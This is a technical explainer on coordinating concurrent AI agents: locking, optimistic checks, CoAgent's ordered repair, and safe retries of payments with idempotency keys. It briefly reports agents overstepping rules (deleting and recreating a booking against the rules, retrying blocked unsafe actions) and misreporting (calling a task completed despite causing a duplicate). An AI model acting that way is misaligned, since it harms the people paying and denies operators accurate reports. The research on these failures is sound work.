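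Database researchers test for serializability by working out which agent must come first. An agent that read something before another agent changed it must come before that other agent. The canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the canary agent must come before the repair agent. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary agent added one, so the repair agent must also come before the canary agent. These requirements form a loop, and no order satisfies both. When there is no loop, the work is always serializable. A loop can occasionally be harmless, because the final state may happen to be right.

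### Why dividing up the work is not enough

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files or records to change. These two agents already worked that way, since one only changed existing deployments and the other only created a new one. Version guards would also have allowed every write, because nobody else had changed the records being written.

Even a guard that checked everything the canary agent had read would have allowed the canary, because geo still had the bad image at 6.1 seconds. Only the repair agent was working from out-of-date information when it wrote. To catch the problem, a guard would have had to treat the list of deployments itself as something the repair agent had read.

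Dividing the work cleanly in advance is also hard. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) had agents remove an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites. The plan gave each agent a separate part of the code, but two of them needed to change the same test file. One also relied on an attribute that an earlier task had deleted. That agent started after the earlier task had finished, so putting the tasks in order didn't prevent the error.

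Running the tasks in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the result was wrong. Mraz and colleagues then showed the failed plan to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan produced correct code, was 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one, and used a similar number of tokens. These results are averages over five runs of a single task, and the planner found the dependencies only after the first plan had failed.

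### Locks held while an agent reasons

Two-phase locking is one of the two classic ways to guarantee serializability. Each job locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Several jobs can read the same record at once, but none of them can change it while another is using it.

When Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case with locks, the agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other to release a lock. The canary agent couldn't add a deployment because the repair agent had locked the list, and the repair agent couldn't change geo because the canary agent had locked it for reading. After about 16 seconds the software cancelled the canary agent's work and restarted it, and the agent had to wait again until the repair agent finished. The two jobs took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns.

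Agents make deadlocks likely because they read so much. They search whole repositories and list every deployment before they decide what matters, and each read adds a lock that they hold throughout their later reasoning. Locking only for the duration of each tool call avoids the waiting, but it doesn't protect the decision because, as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix*, the lock is gone by the time the agent plans its next step.

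Cursor, which makes the code editor, had similar trouble with larger teams of agents. Its agents used a lock on a shared file to claim tasks, and Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some agents forgot to release the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't help. Ordinary code should therefore take and release any locks, just as it should keep the version numbers for a version guard. This would prevent forgotten locks, but agents would still have to wait for one another.

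### Checking a whole task at the end

Optimistic control of a whole task lets every agent work without waiting. The system records everything each agent reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has changed. If nothing has, all the writes take effect together. Otherwise the system discards them and the agent starts again. A version guard applies the same idea to a single write.

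In the canary case this took 63.7 seconds, longer than having the agents take turns. The canary agent had first read about every deployment, so all three repairs conflicted with its work, including the two that had nothing to do with geo. The system threw away about 32 seconds of work to correct one wrong field.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) defines a strict standard called cognitive serializability, under which every value the agent saw while reasoning must be unchanged when its writes take effect. It also offers a weaker standard, which requires rechecking the proposed action against current facts and policy. The two standards resemble a version guard and a condition guard, respectively. The paper's prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit, which is negligible compared with the time an agent takes to repeat its reasoning.

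Both classic methods also require a system that can hold back or undo a write. Optimistic control needs to keep writes in a private buffer, but a change to a live cluster has to run on the cluster, and an agent that is debugging needs to see the change's effect before it can continue. Locking has to cancel an agent after a deadlock and undo its writes. A database can undo changes to its own records, but it can't recall an email or a payment.

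### How CoAgent repairs plans instead of restarting them

CoAgent relies on something that an ordinary database program lacks, which is a model that can work out whether a change matters to its plan. In the following steps, "earlier" and "later" refer to an order that CoAgent assigns, not to the clock:

1. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. The final result has to match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
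2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent gives it the value that belongs to its place in the order. This includes what earlier agents have written so far and leaves out what later agents have written.
3. Each write takes effect immediately. The tool that makes it also registers an inverse, an action that restores the previous state.
4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context before its next reasoning step. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the affected steps.
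5. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent has changed the same thing, CoAgent uses the inverses to undo the later change, applies the earlier one, and then reapplies the later one.
6. If a tool has no inverse, as with a payment, CoAgent holds the call until every earlier agent has finished.

In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it fixed geo, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which read geo again and corrected the canary's image with a single command. The canary agent finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the change to geo and kept the rest of its work. Both jobs took 32.8 seconds in total, one second longer than without coordination. In the reverse order, the repair agent would have received a notice about the new deployment instead.

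Agents that change the same things need a fixed order, and notices of changes have to go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose x and y are both 16, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. If each agent then gets notice of the other's change, both write 4, then 2, and they never finish. If only the second agent gets notice, the first leaves x at 8 and the second corrects y to 4.

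The inverse has to be ready before the write, because the write may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents. But an inverse restores only the data. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that outsiders can see a reversible change before the software undoes it, so a customer may already have acted on it.

The Atomix system also holds back actions that can't be undone. In a test with emails, it sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. The result depends on someone having correctly labelled the email tool as irreversible.

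### Results on ten conflicting workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five simulated office tasks and five tasks on a live cluster. For each, they wrote a second task designed to conflict with it. Two agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash then worked on each pair ten times under every method.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Token cost compared with taking turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 13% of trials correct |
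| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Whole-task optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Within 5% of the correctness of taking turns |

The 13% figure shows how badly agents do on tasks chosen to conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams of agents fail. The comparison between methods is more useful, although Lyu and colleagues built every method themselves, including the locking and optimistic versions, and tested only two agents at a time.

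CoAgent's guarantee of serializability depends on three assumptions. Each agent must do its job correctly when working alone. Every action on shared state must go through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, so the guarantee doesn't cover edits a person makes directly to the cluster. The model must also judge each notice correctly and repair the right steps.

In 5 of 100 trials, the model received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. If every conflict carried a 5% risk, a job with ten conflicts would have a 40% chance of at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95^10). Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they didn't test this. Such a mistake produces no error message, so an operator should have ordinary code check the final state. In the canary case, one query for any deployment still using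 the bad image would have been enough.

Declaring every tool's reads, writes and inverse takes work, so Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent build the tools as they were needed. Over 71 cluster tasks it built 25 tools, and all 12 that wrote to the cluster had a working inverse. But if a declaration leaves out something the tool reads, CoAgent doesn't send a notice when that thing changes.

### When locking may be worth the wait

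Khan, whose detector for sessions with concurrent changes appeared earlier, also compared ways of preventing these faults. Khan recommends locking where wasting a model call is worse than losing collaboration. This seems to contradict the CoAgent results, perhaps because Khan tested a different kind of locking on much shorter work. When an agent couldn't get a lock, the software dropped the operation instead of making the agent wait.

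In one test, an editor agent and a reviewer agent worked on the same document. With no control, an agent acted on out-of-date text in all 100 sessions. Locking prevented this, but the software dropped the reviewer's change every time. Losing that change may be acceptable if the second contribution is optional, such as another opinion on a draft, but not for the canary agent, whose job still had to be done.

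The evidence that locking saves model calls is also weak. Khan notes that software could skip the call when an agent fails to get a lock, but the tested version still made the call. On a support-ticket task, locking raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same comparison, the cost of an optimistic method that checked each write was not clearly different from the cost of using no control, although a more sensitive test found that the method used about 8% more tokens on one task.

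The cost of the optimistic method depended on how often it had to discard work. In 155 sessions with GPT-4o mini, Khan found that

`extra token cost ≈ 108% × share of attempts discarded`

The agents use about 11% more tokens if the system discards one attempt in ten, and nearly twice as many if it discards nine in ten. Locking used almost no extra tokens in these sessions, but the estimated time grew several-fold with 16 agents. Khan therefore favours optimistic checks where conflicts are rare or moderate, and the recommendation to lock applies to fewer cases.

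Optimistic checks also missed some faults. On the support-ticket task, 3% of sessions still went wrong because an agent read an outdated ticket and passed its decision to another agent without writing anything. The system checked reads only when an agent wrote, so it never checked the read behind that decision. An operator can close this gap by treating a message to another agent as a write.

### What the system can see an agent read

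Any optimistic method has to track what an agent read. Khan's S-Bus does this with the request log described earlier. In one example, an agent writes a database migration (a script that changes the database's structure) based on version 3 of a shared description of the database. Another agent then updates the description to version 4. S-Bus rejects the migration because the log lists version 3 as the one the first agent read, and that agent has to read the description again.

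In a test on planning data systems, 590 of 639 writes relied on an out-of-date view when S-Bus's check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on. These figures account only for reads that S-Bus could observe, and on one workload it could observe 26.1% of reads within a single step. Even with a log of the whole session, Khan puts the upper limit for that workload below 70%, after allowing for the agents' overreporting.

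This limit matters when choosing a method because S-Bus can't protect a reference it can't detect. CoAgent avoids the problem by forcing every action through declared tools, but this requires building those tools.

S-Bus also works only for some ways of sharing. Khan recommends it where each agent writes its own record and reads shared records. When several agents wrote to the same text, the results contradicted themselves in 100% of runs with S-Bus and 85.6% without it. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed. In that situation, it is better to have agents take turns or to make one agent responsible for the final text.

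Researchers disagree about how often real teams of agents have these problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor communication are really concurrency faults. MAST, a study of multi-agent failures, labels 36.9% of failures as misalignment between agents, which *Position* attributes to out-of-date reads and inconsistent state. But Khan's detector found no such faults in 600 public traces from MAST. Although few of the agents in those traces shared editable data, the result suggests that the 36.9% overstates how often timing was to blame.

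### Separate workspaces and later merging

Programmers usually avoid these conflicts by giving each person a copy of the code and merging the changes afterwards. Agents can do the same with git worktrees, which are separate working folders for one code repository. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) built a system in which a manager agent divides the work among several engineer agents, each with its own worktree. Each engineer tests its changes before the manager merges them, then fixes any merge conflicts.

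Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, kept all the agents in one workspace instead. Their system, STORM, rejects an agent's write if any file that agent has read has since changed. It then returns the current text and a list of the changes, so the agent can correct its edit while it still has the rest of its work in context.

Both groups used Commit0-Lite, in which agents write software libraries, and PaperBench, in which they reproduce research papers. These are the scores out of 100:

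| Study and model | Test | One agent | Shared workspace, instructions only | Separate workspaces | Shared workspace, checked writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | Not tested |
| Geng and Neubig, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commit0-Lite | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
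| Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PaperBench | 68.7 | Not tested | 72.7 | 74.1 |

In Geng and Neubig's tests, agents did better in separate workspaces than in a shared one where only instructions kept them apart. But separate workspaces did worse than STORM, a shared workspace in which software checked every write. Whether agents share a workspace therefore seems to matter less than whether something detects conflicts early. STORM also had agents leave comments explaining their code, so the checks may not account for the whole gain. With two other models, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent, but its average score across the Commit0-Lite libraries was lower.

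Merging detects conflicts late, and it misses many of them. Suppose one agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by its old name. The two changes are in different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. *Claim Plane* (2026) notes that worktrees keep the agents' files apart but don't establish that their planned changes are compatible. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore recommends running integration tests after the merge, in addition to each branch's own tests.

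According to the handbook, Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy of the code. But if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, that approval usually applies in every worktree of the repository. An operator who wants an approval to cover only one agent's work needs stronger separation than worktrees provide.

Separate workspaces saved little time in Geng and Neubig's tests. On Commit0-Lite, four engineer agents took more than twice as long as one agent and cost over four times as much, partly because changes were merged and tested one at a time. Increasing the number of engineer agents from four to eight lowered the score. Cursor removed a similar bottleneck by letting hundreds of worker agents merge their own changes. Lin says the team accepted a small, steady number of errors in return and recommends a final clean-up before release. Accepting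 errors and fixing them later can work for source code, but not for payments.

Agents also can't make a private copy of a live cluster and merge it back later. The canary agent could have prepared its settings in a separate folder, but it would still have needed to compare them with geo's current image when it applied them.

### Choosing a method

The recommendations differ mainly because the studies looked at different kinds of work. Khan's agents made short decisions, so discarding an attempt wasted only one model call. Lyu and colleagues' agents worked through many steps, and a restart discarded them all. Their tasks were also designed to conflict, which makes both waiting and restarting look worse than they would in a team whose agents seldom conflict. Undoing changes matters most for CoAgent, which lets writes take effect before it is clear whether they can be kept.

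| Kind of work | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Short steps that seldom conflict | Check all the agent's reads at each write |
| Short steps on one busy record, where waiting or skipping is acceptable | Locks that ordinary code takes and releases |
| Long tasks that often conflict, with changes that can be undone | An order fixed at launch, with notices and selective repair |
| Code with good tests | Separate workspaces, with tests after each merge |
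| Actions that cannot be undone | Hold them until every earlier agent has finished |

Many jobs don't need several agents at once. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents with and without parallel helpers on 354 tasks. Depending on the agent, adding helpers changed the share of tasks completed by anywhere from a drop of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3, and used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. Problems with shared files and merging were one of the four main types of failure.

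Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that parallel subagents gained about 1 to 5 points in tests passed, at up to 3.8 times the cost. On hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, they got most of that gain with a single agent by telling it, in one added sentence, to study the program it had to reproduce before writing any code. An agent working alone can't conflict with other agents, but it can still act on stale observations if people or other programs change its files.

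## What an agent should do after a blocked or uncertain action

Every guard stops some actions, and the agent then has to decide what to do next. Suppose its software sends the £2,400 payment for invoice 4471 to a payment provider. Apart from success, there are three possible results:

- A guard refuses the payment because a condition no longer holds, for example because the manager has withdrawn the approval. No money has moved.
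- The payment fails, and the provider reports why, such as an invalid account number. No money has moved here either.
- No reply arrives within 30 seconds. The provider may have made the payment, may still be working on it, or may never have received the request.

Sending the request again is a poor default in all three cases. After a refusal, the condition is still false. After a failure, a retry helps only if the cause was temporary, such as an overloaded server. After a lost reply, a retry may pay the supplier twice.

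### What to tell the model after a refusal

Zheng and colleagues tested how the explanation for a block affects what models do next. They used 1,839 blocked actions from four small open models. In every case the change had made the action unsafe, so no retry could be right. The table shows how often each model tried again anyway:

| What the model learned | Gemma4-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | All |
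|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a lagging copy of the record | 43.3% | 96.5% | 21.8% | 26.9% | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the true current record | 9.8% | 86.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the true current record | 6.0% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.6% |

A lagging copy can still show the record as it was before the change, which makes a retry look reasonable. For three of the models, replacing that copy with the true record produced most of the improvement. Llama mostly ignored the true record and stopped only when the notice described the block as a failed precondition. Naming the condition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 points, less than the five points Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Naming it is still worthwhile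 because the guard already has the information.

Even with the best notice, the models made about 29 unsafe attempts, so the guard has to apply the same test to every attempt. The experiment included no blocks after harmless changes, so it doesn't show whether a clearer notice discourages safe retries, such as a retry after an auditor's note triggers a version guard.

### When the reply is lost

A timeout looks the same to the agent whatever happened to the request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out where each response leads. For the payment, the results are:

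| What happened to the first request | Retry with the same idempotency key | Retry with a new key or none | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ended without paying | One payment | One payment | No payment |
| It is still running and will pay | One payment | Two payments | One payment |
| It paid, but the reply was lost | One payment | Two payments | One payment |

An idempotency key is a unique value that the client sends with a request so that the server can recognize a repeat and not carry it out twice. The RetryBench rule for when a retry is justified is

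`valid key  or  for every possible history w: (w has ended and w had no effect)`

A history is possible if it fits what the agent has seen. For example, a search that finds no payment doesn't rule one out, because the payment may still be processing or the search results may be out of date.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle uncertain outcomes in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email, ticket and deployment services. When a write had gone through but its reply was lost, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%. The rates rose to 8% and 47% when the server completed the write but returned an HTTP 500 error, which reports a server fault. Software should therefore treat such an error as an unknown outcome unless the service guarantees that nothing happened.

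The strongest models did much worse when the first request took effect 90 seconds after they sent it. They checked while it was still running, found nothing, retried, and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agent receives no error when this happens, so only an idempotency key sent with the original request can help.

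### Checking before a retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check in software between the model and its tools. After an unclear reply, the software waits briefly and then reads the outside system to see whether the intended result is there:

1. If the result is there, the software reports success without retrying.
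2. If the result is absent, it sends the request again with the same idempotency key.
3. If the reading is inconclusive, it checks again, up to a fixed limit.

The check has to cover the whole result. An invoice record may exist but lack its amount, so checking only that the record exists would miss a half-finished write.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite, using 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer account and send a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice. The comparison favors the method, since the baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The success rate on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%, but the published success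 condition checks only the customer's status and activation time, so a run that sent two welcome messages could apparently still count as a success.

In a separate test of the method's parts, checking without retrying did about as well as the full method. Checking alone completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20%, while checking and then retrying completed 72%, with duplicates in 28%. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking accounts for most of the benefit. Li's tests of a similar wrapper suggest that strong models gain little from it because they already check. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the work exactly once in 77% of runs, with or without the wrapper.

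Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within T seconds if the first request never runs. To do so, it must send a second request at some point in those T seconds. Now suppose the first request is only slow, and takes effect δ seconds after the timeout. If reads lag by λ seconds and

`δ > T + λ`

then everything the agent sees before it retries is the same in both cases. It retries in both, and in the second case it pays twice.

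Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. The software should wait for that time plus the read delay after sending the request. When requests took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly one result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait gave exactly one result in only 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. When every write supported an idempotency key and the software attached one, 94% of runs succeeded in 1.5 minutes.

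Sometimes the outcome of an action does not exist yet when the agent checks for it. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes a card payment that a shop submits at second 10 and settles at second 300. An agent takes over the order at second 120, when even the authoritative record returns "unknown". A retry with a new key would charge the customer twice, but the agent can wait, check again and still ship before the deadline at second 600. In tests with three Gemini models, the agents had a tool that returned a reliable status and used it almost every time. They took an irreversible step before the outcome existed in only 0.4% of runs. Waiting fails when the outcome arrives after the deadline, and in those cases always waiting for confirmation lost the shop an average of $245 per order.

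### Making a repeat harmless

Idempotency keys handle both lost replies and slow requests. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the first result for each key and returns it whenever the same key arrives again. Stripe rejects a repeat whose details differ from the original. Adyen, another payment company, tells clients they can safely retry with the same key after a timeout. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%, with no other change.

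The remaining duplicates came from using the keys wrongly. When the agent resent a request that was still running with its original key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% caused a duplicate. In two more, the agent invented a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates. Some models can also choose the wrong key when the prompt contains more than one. In Liu and colleagues' RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt contained only that key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it used the correct one in only 10. Two larger models chose correctly every time. As with version numbers, ordinary code should create the key, store it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

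The server has to honour the key as well. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a web standard for keys, which is still a draft, and warn that clients can't assume a server will honour them. Keys also expire. Stripe may remove a key once it is 24 hours old, after which reusing it starts a new payment. Chargebee, a billing company, recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes. An agent that resumes a stalled task the next morning may therefore have no protection, even if it reuses the original key. Stripe also saves error results, so retrying with the same key after a 500 error returns the same error and doesn't show what happened.

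Some systems calculate the key from the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that build it from selected input fields and return the earlier result if the same key arrives within 24 hours. If those fields are only the supplier and the amount, the tool would treat a second genuine payment of £2,400 on the same day as a repeat and not send it. Including the invoice number avoids this. Mansoor and colleagues include a time interval in the calculation. If the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next interval, the key changes and no longer protects against a duplicate.

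An idempotency key identifies a request, so it doesn't stop someone else from producing the same effect. If a colleague pays invoice 4471 by hand and the agent then submits its own payment, the agent's key is new to the provider and the supplier gets paid twice. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard with a similar fault. It checked for a marker that usually accompanied the effect instead of the effect itself, so it let duplicates through whenever another program had done the work without leaving the marker. The payment needs a condition such as "the invoice is unpaid" in addition to the key.

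An idempotency key does not show that the action is still right. If the first request never ran, the retry makes the payment, and conditions may have changed since the original check. The software has to check the approval and the other conditions again before it resends the request.

### Undoing an action

A compensating action reverses an earlier one, as a refund reverses a charge. It is a new write, so it needs its own key and its own check of the current state. It also doesn't erase the earlier action. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it is later refunded, because the customer had still paid twice before the refund.

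Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix, like CoAgent, combines compensation with holding back actions it can't reverse. For a holiday booking, it would reserve the flight and hotel immediately but hold the confirmation email until the whole booking was ready. If the flight failed, it would cancel the reservations in reverse order and discard the email.

In a test on 30 retail tasks with GPT-4.1, where every tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Six other methods, including compensation alone, managed 0% to 7%. Returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the work reached 53%. In the email test described earlier, however, checkpoint replay sent 200 of the 500 invalid emails that Atomix held back, and compensation alone sent 400. Atomix also sent 300 when the email tool was deliberately mislabeled.

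Compensation can fail, for example if a hotel refuses to cancel. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and Atomix can only record which one went through. Holding an email back also doesn't help if the software later sends it and the reply gets lost.

### Limiting retries and involving a person

A retry limit stops an agent from repeating an action indefinitely, but even a limit of one retry allows one duplicate. The limit also has to cover every software layer. If an agent makes up to three attempts and the library beneath it silently retries each one three times, the service may receive 12 requests. Li found that hidden retries reduced the share of runs with exactly one result from 72% to 50%, because they created duplicates before the model saw any error. Operators should switch off hidden retries for writes that have no key.

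When the software can't settle the outcome, the agent should hand the case to a person who can. When the strongest models in Li's tests had no way to look up a write, they asked a simulated operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could look up the result, they relied on the lookup, which couldn't show requests that were still running, and caused duplicates in about 30%. Software can also make an agent less likely to ask. When GPT-6 Sol was told that a wrapper would verify before any retry, it asked for help in 3% of runs with slow requests, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

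An agent that notices a problem may not report it. In a small exploratory test by Kadu and colleagues, an application altered a clinic booking after the agent had submitted it. The agent noticed the change in all three runs, but each time it tried to delete and recreate the booking, which the rules prohibited, even though it could have reported the error.

Li tested three agent products, including GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and they caused duplicates about as often as a minimal test program running the same models. Evidence from real use is mostly anecdotal. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring agents from checkpoints, cites a report titled "Agent calls tools twice after permission approval". *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shopping agent that put 72 unrequested eggs in a cart, which its user then checked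 out, but this action was unwanted rather than repeated. Some duplicates probably go unnoticed, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's runs that produced one.

### The timed-out payment, step by step

The software can handle most of this without asking the model to judge anything. For invoice 4471, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Before sending**, it creates a random key and stores it with the exact request, so that a crash can't lose it. It sends the payment at 11:30:00.
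2. **At 11:30:30**, with no reply, it records the outcome as unknown and blocks any other payment of that invoice.
3. It asks the provider for the payment's status, using the provider's own record and not a copy in the accounts system. If the provider has paid, the software records this and stops. If the provider confirms that the attempt ended without paying, the software corrects the cause and starts again with a new key and fresh checks.
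4. If the payment is pending or the provider shows nothing, code checks that the approval is still valid, the supplier's account is unchanged and nobody else has paid the invoice. If any check fails, the software doesn't resend. It asks the provider to cancel the first request, which may still go through, and alerts the manager.
5. If every check passes and the key is still valid, it sends the identical request with the same key. This counts as the same use of the manager's approval. Under the draft standard, a reply with code 409 means that the first request is still running, so the software waits and returns to step 3.
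6. If the provider doesn't support keys, the software waits for the longest guaranteed processing time plus the read delay, then looks again. It repeats the checks in step 4 and resends only if there is still no payment. If the provider guarantees no such limit, it doesn't resend.
7. After three attempts or 15 minutes, whichever comes first, it hands the case to a person with the key, the times and every reply. The agent reports the payment as "outcome unknown", not as completed or failed.
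8. If two payments appear later, the person requests a refund of the second by its payment number, with a separate key for the refund, and tells the manager and the supplier about the duplicate.
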